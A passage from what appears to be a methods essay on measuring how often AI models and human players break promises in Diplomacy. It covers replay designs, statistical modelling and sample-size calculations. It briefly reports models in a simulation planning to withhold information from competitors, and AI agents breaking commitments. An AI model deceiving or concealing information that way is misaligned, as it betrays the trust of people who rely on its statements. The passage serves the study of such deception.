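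Measuring promises would still miss some deception. The thesis also describes a simulation in which models gathered resources and talked freely, without having to announce anything. Competing models often planned to keep quiet about what they knew. A Diplomacy study would need to report such silence separately or state that it measures only promises.

### Replaying the same positions

Full games are slow and expensive, and no two are alike. A cheaper design would have people and models write the next messages and orders for positions from past games, given the conversations up to that point.

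Duffy and colleagues have already built a tool, Critical State Analysis, that replays a single turn with language models. They replay the turn 30 to 120 times, using about one-eightieth of the text processing needed for the same number of full games. 120 repeats can cost less than $10. They used the tool to test prompts and methods of persuasion, but it could also record promises and orders.

Having AI and human players replay the same position gives everyone the same country, allies and temptation to cheat, so a losing position can't be the reason one group breaks more promises. People would remember a position if they replayed it 30 times, so each position would need many different people.

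The analysis has to account for lies being more likely in some positions than in others, and for some people lying more than others. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) compares people and AI models using a statistical model that handles both kinds of variation. Adapted to Diplomacy, it would estimate the chance of a broken promise based on whether the player is human or AI, with separate adjustments for each position and each individual player.

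However, replays lose much of what makes people honest in Diplomacy. A person who takes over France halfway through a game hasn't built the alliance with England and won't have to face England next turn. Breaking a promise that a stranger made also resembles departing from an assigned announcement, so the study should count only promises that the new player makes. The study can't show how a player builds trust over several game years and then betrays it.

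The choice of positions would also affect the rates. If researchers pick dramatic turns, both people and models will probably lie more than usual. The comparison could still be fair, but the rates wouldn't describe ordinary games. The positions should come from unpublished games, since a model may have seen well-known ones in training. Replays are therefore best for testing whether people and models respond differently to the same temptation, while full games are needed to measure how often each lies overall.

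### How many games would it take?

Suppose the true rates of broken commitments per message are the ones the software reported in 2024, 1.5 per cent for people and 0.76 per cent for the AI. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one when there is none. If every message were independent, the number needed from each side would be

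*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.015 and *p*₂ is 0.0076. This gives about 3,200 messages a side.

Messages from the same player tend to resemble each other, which raises that number. If each player sends 107 messages per game, as people did in 2024, and the correlation (ρ) between a player's messages is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 0.02 × 106 = 3.12, and each side needs about 10,000 messages. Nobody has published a value of ρ for broken commitments, so 0.02 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

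| Correlation within a player-game | Messages a side | Player-games a side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 30 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 20,200 | 189 |

Having players send more messages wouldn't help much. With a correlation of 0.02 between messages from the same player-game, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 50 independent messages, so the study would need at least 64 player-games a side. Counting promises instead of messages wouldn't reduce the number of messages needed by much either. If people break one promise in six and the AI breaks one in twelve, about 240 independent promises a side would be enough. But if only 8 per cent of messages contain a promise, collecting 240 promises takes about 3,000 messages.

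With one AI and six people in each game, the large number of human messages partly makes up for the small number of AI messages. If the correlation is 0.02 and the AI also sends 107 messages a game, about 42 games would be enough. Filling the 252 human seats in those games would cost roughly $17,600 at the $70 a game that players received in 2024. The number of games needed is probably higher, because players in the same game affect each other's behaviour and some labels will be wrong. Comparing two human skill groups with the AI would also take more games, since each group would fill only some of the human seats.
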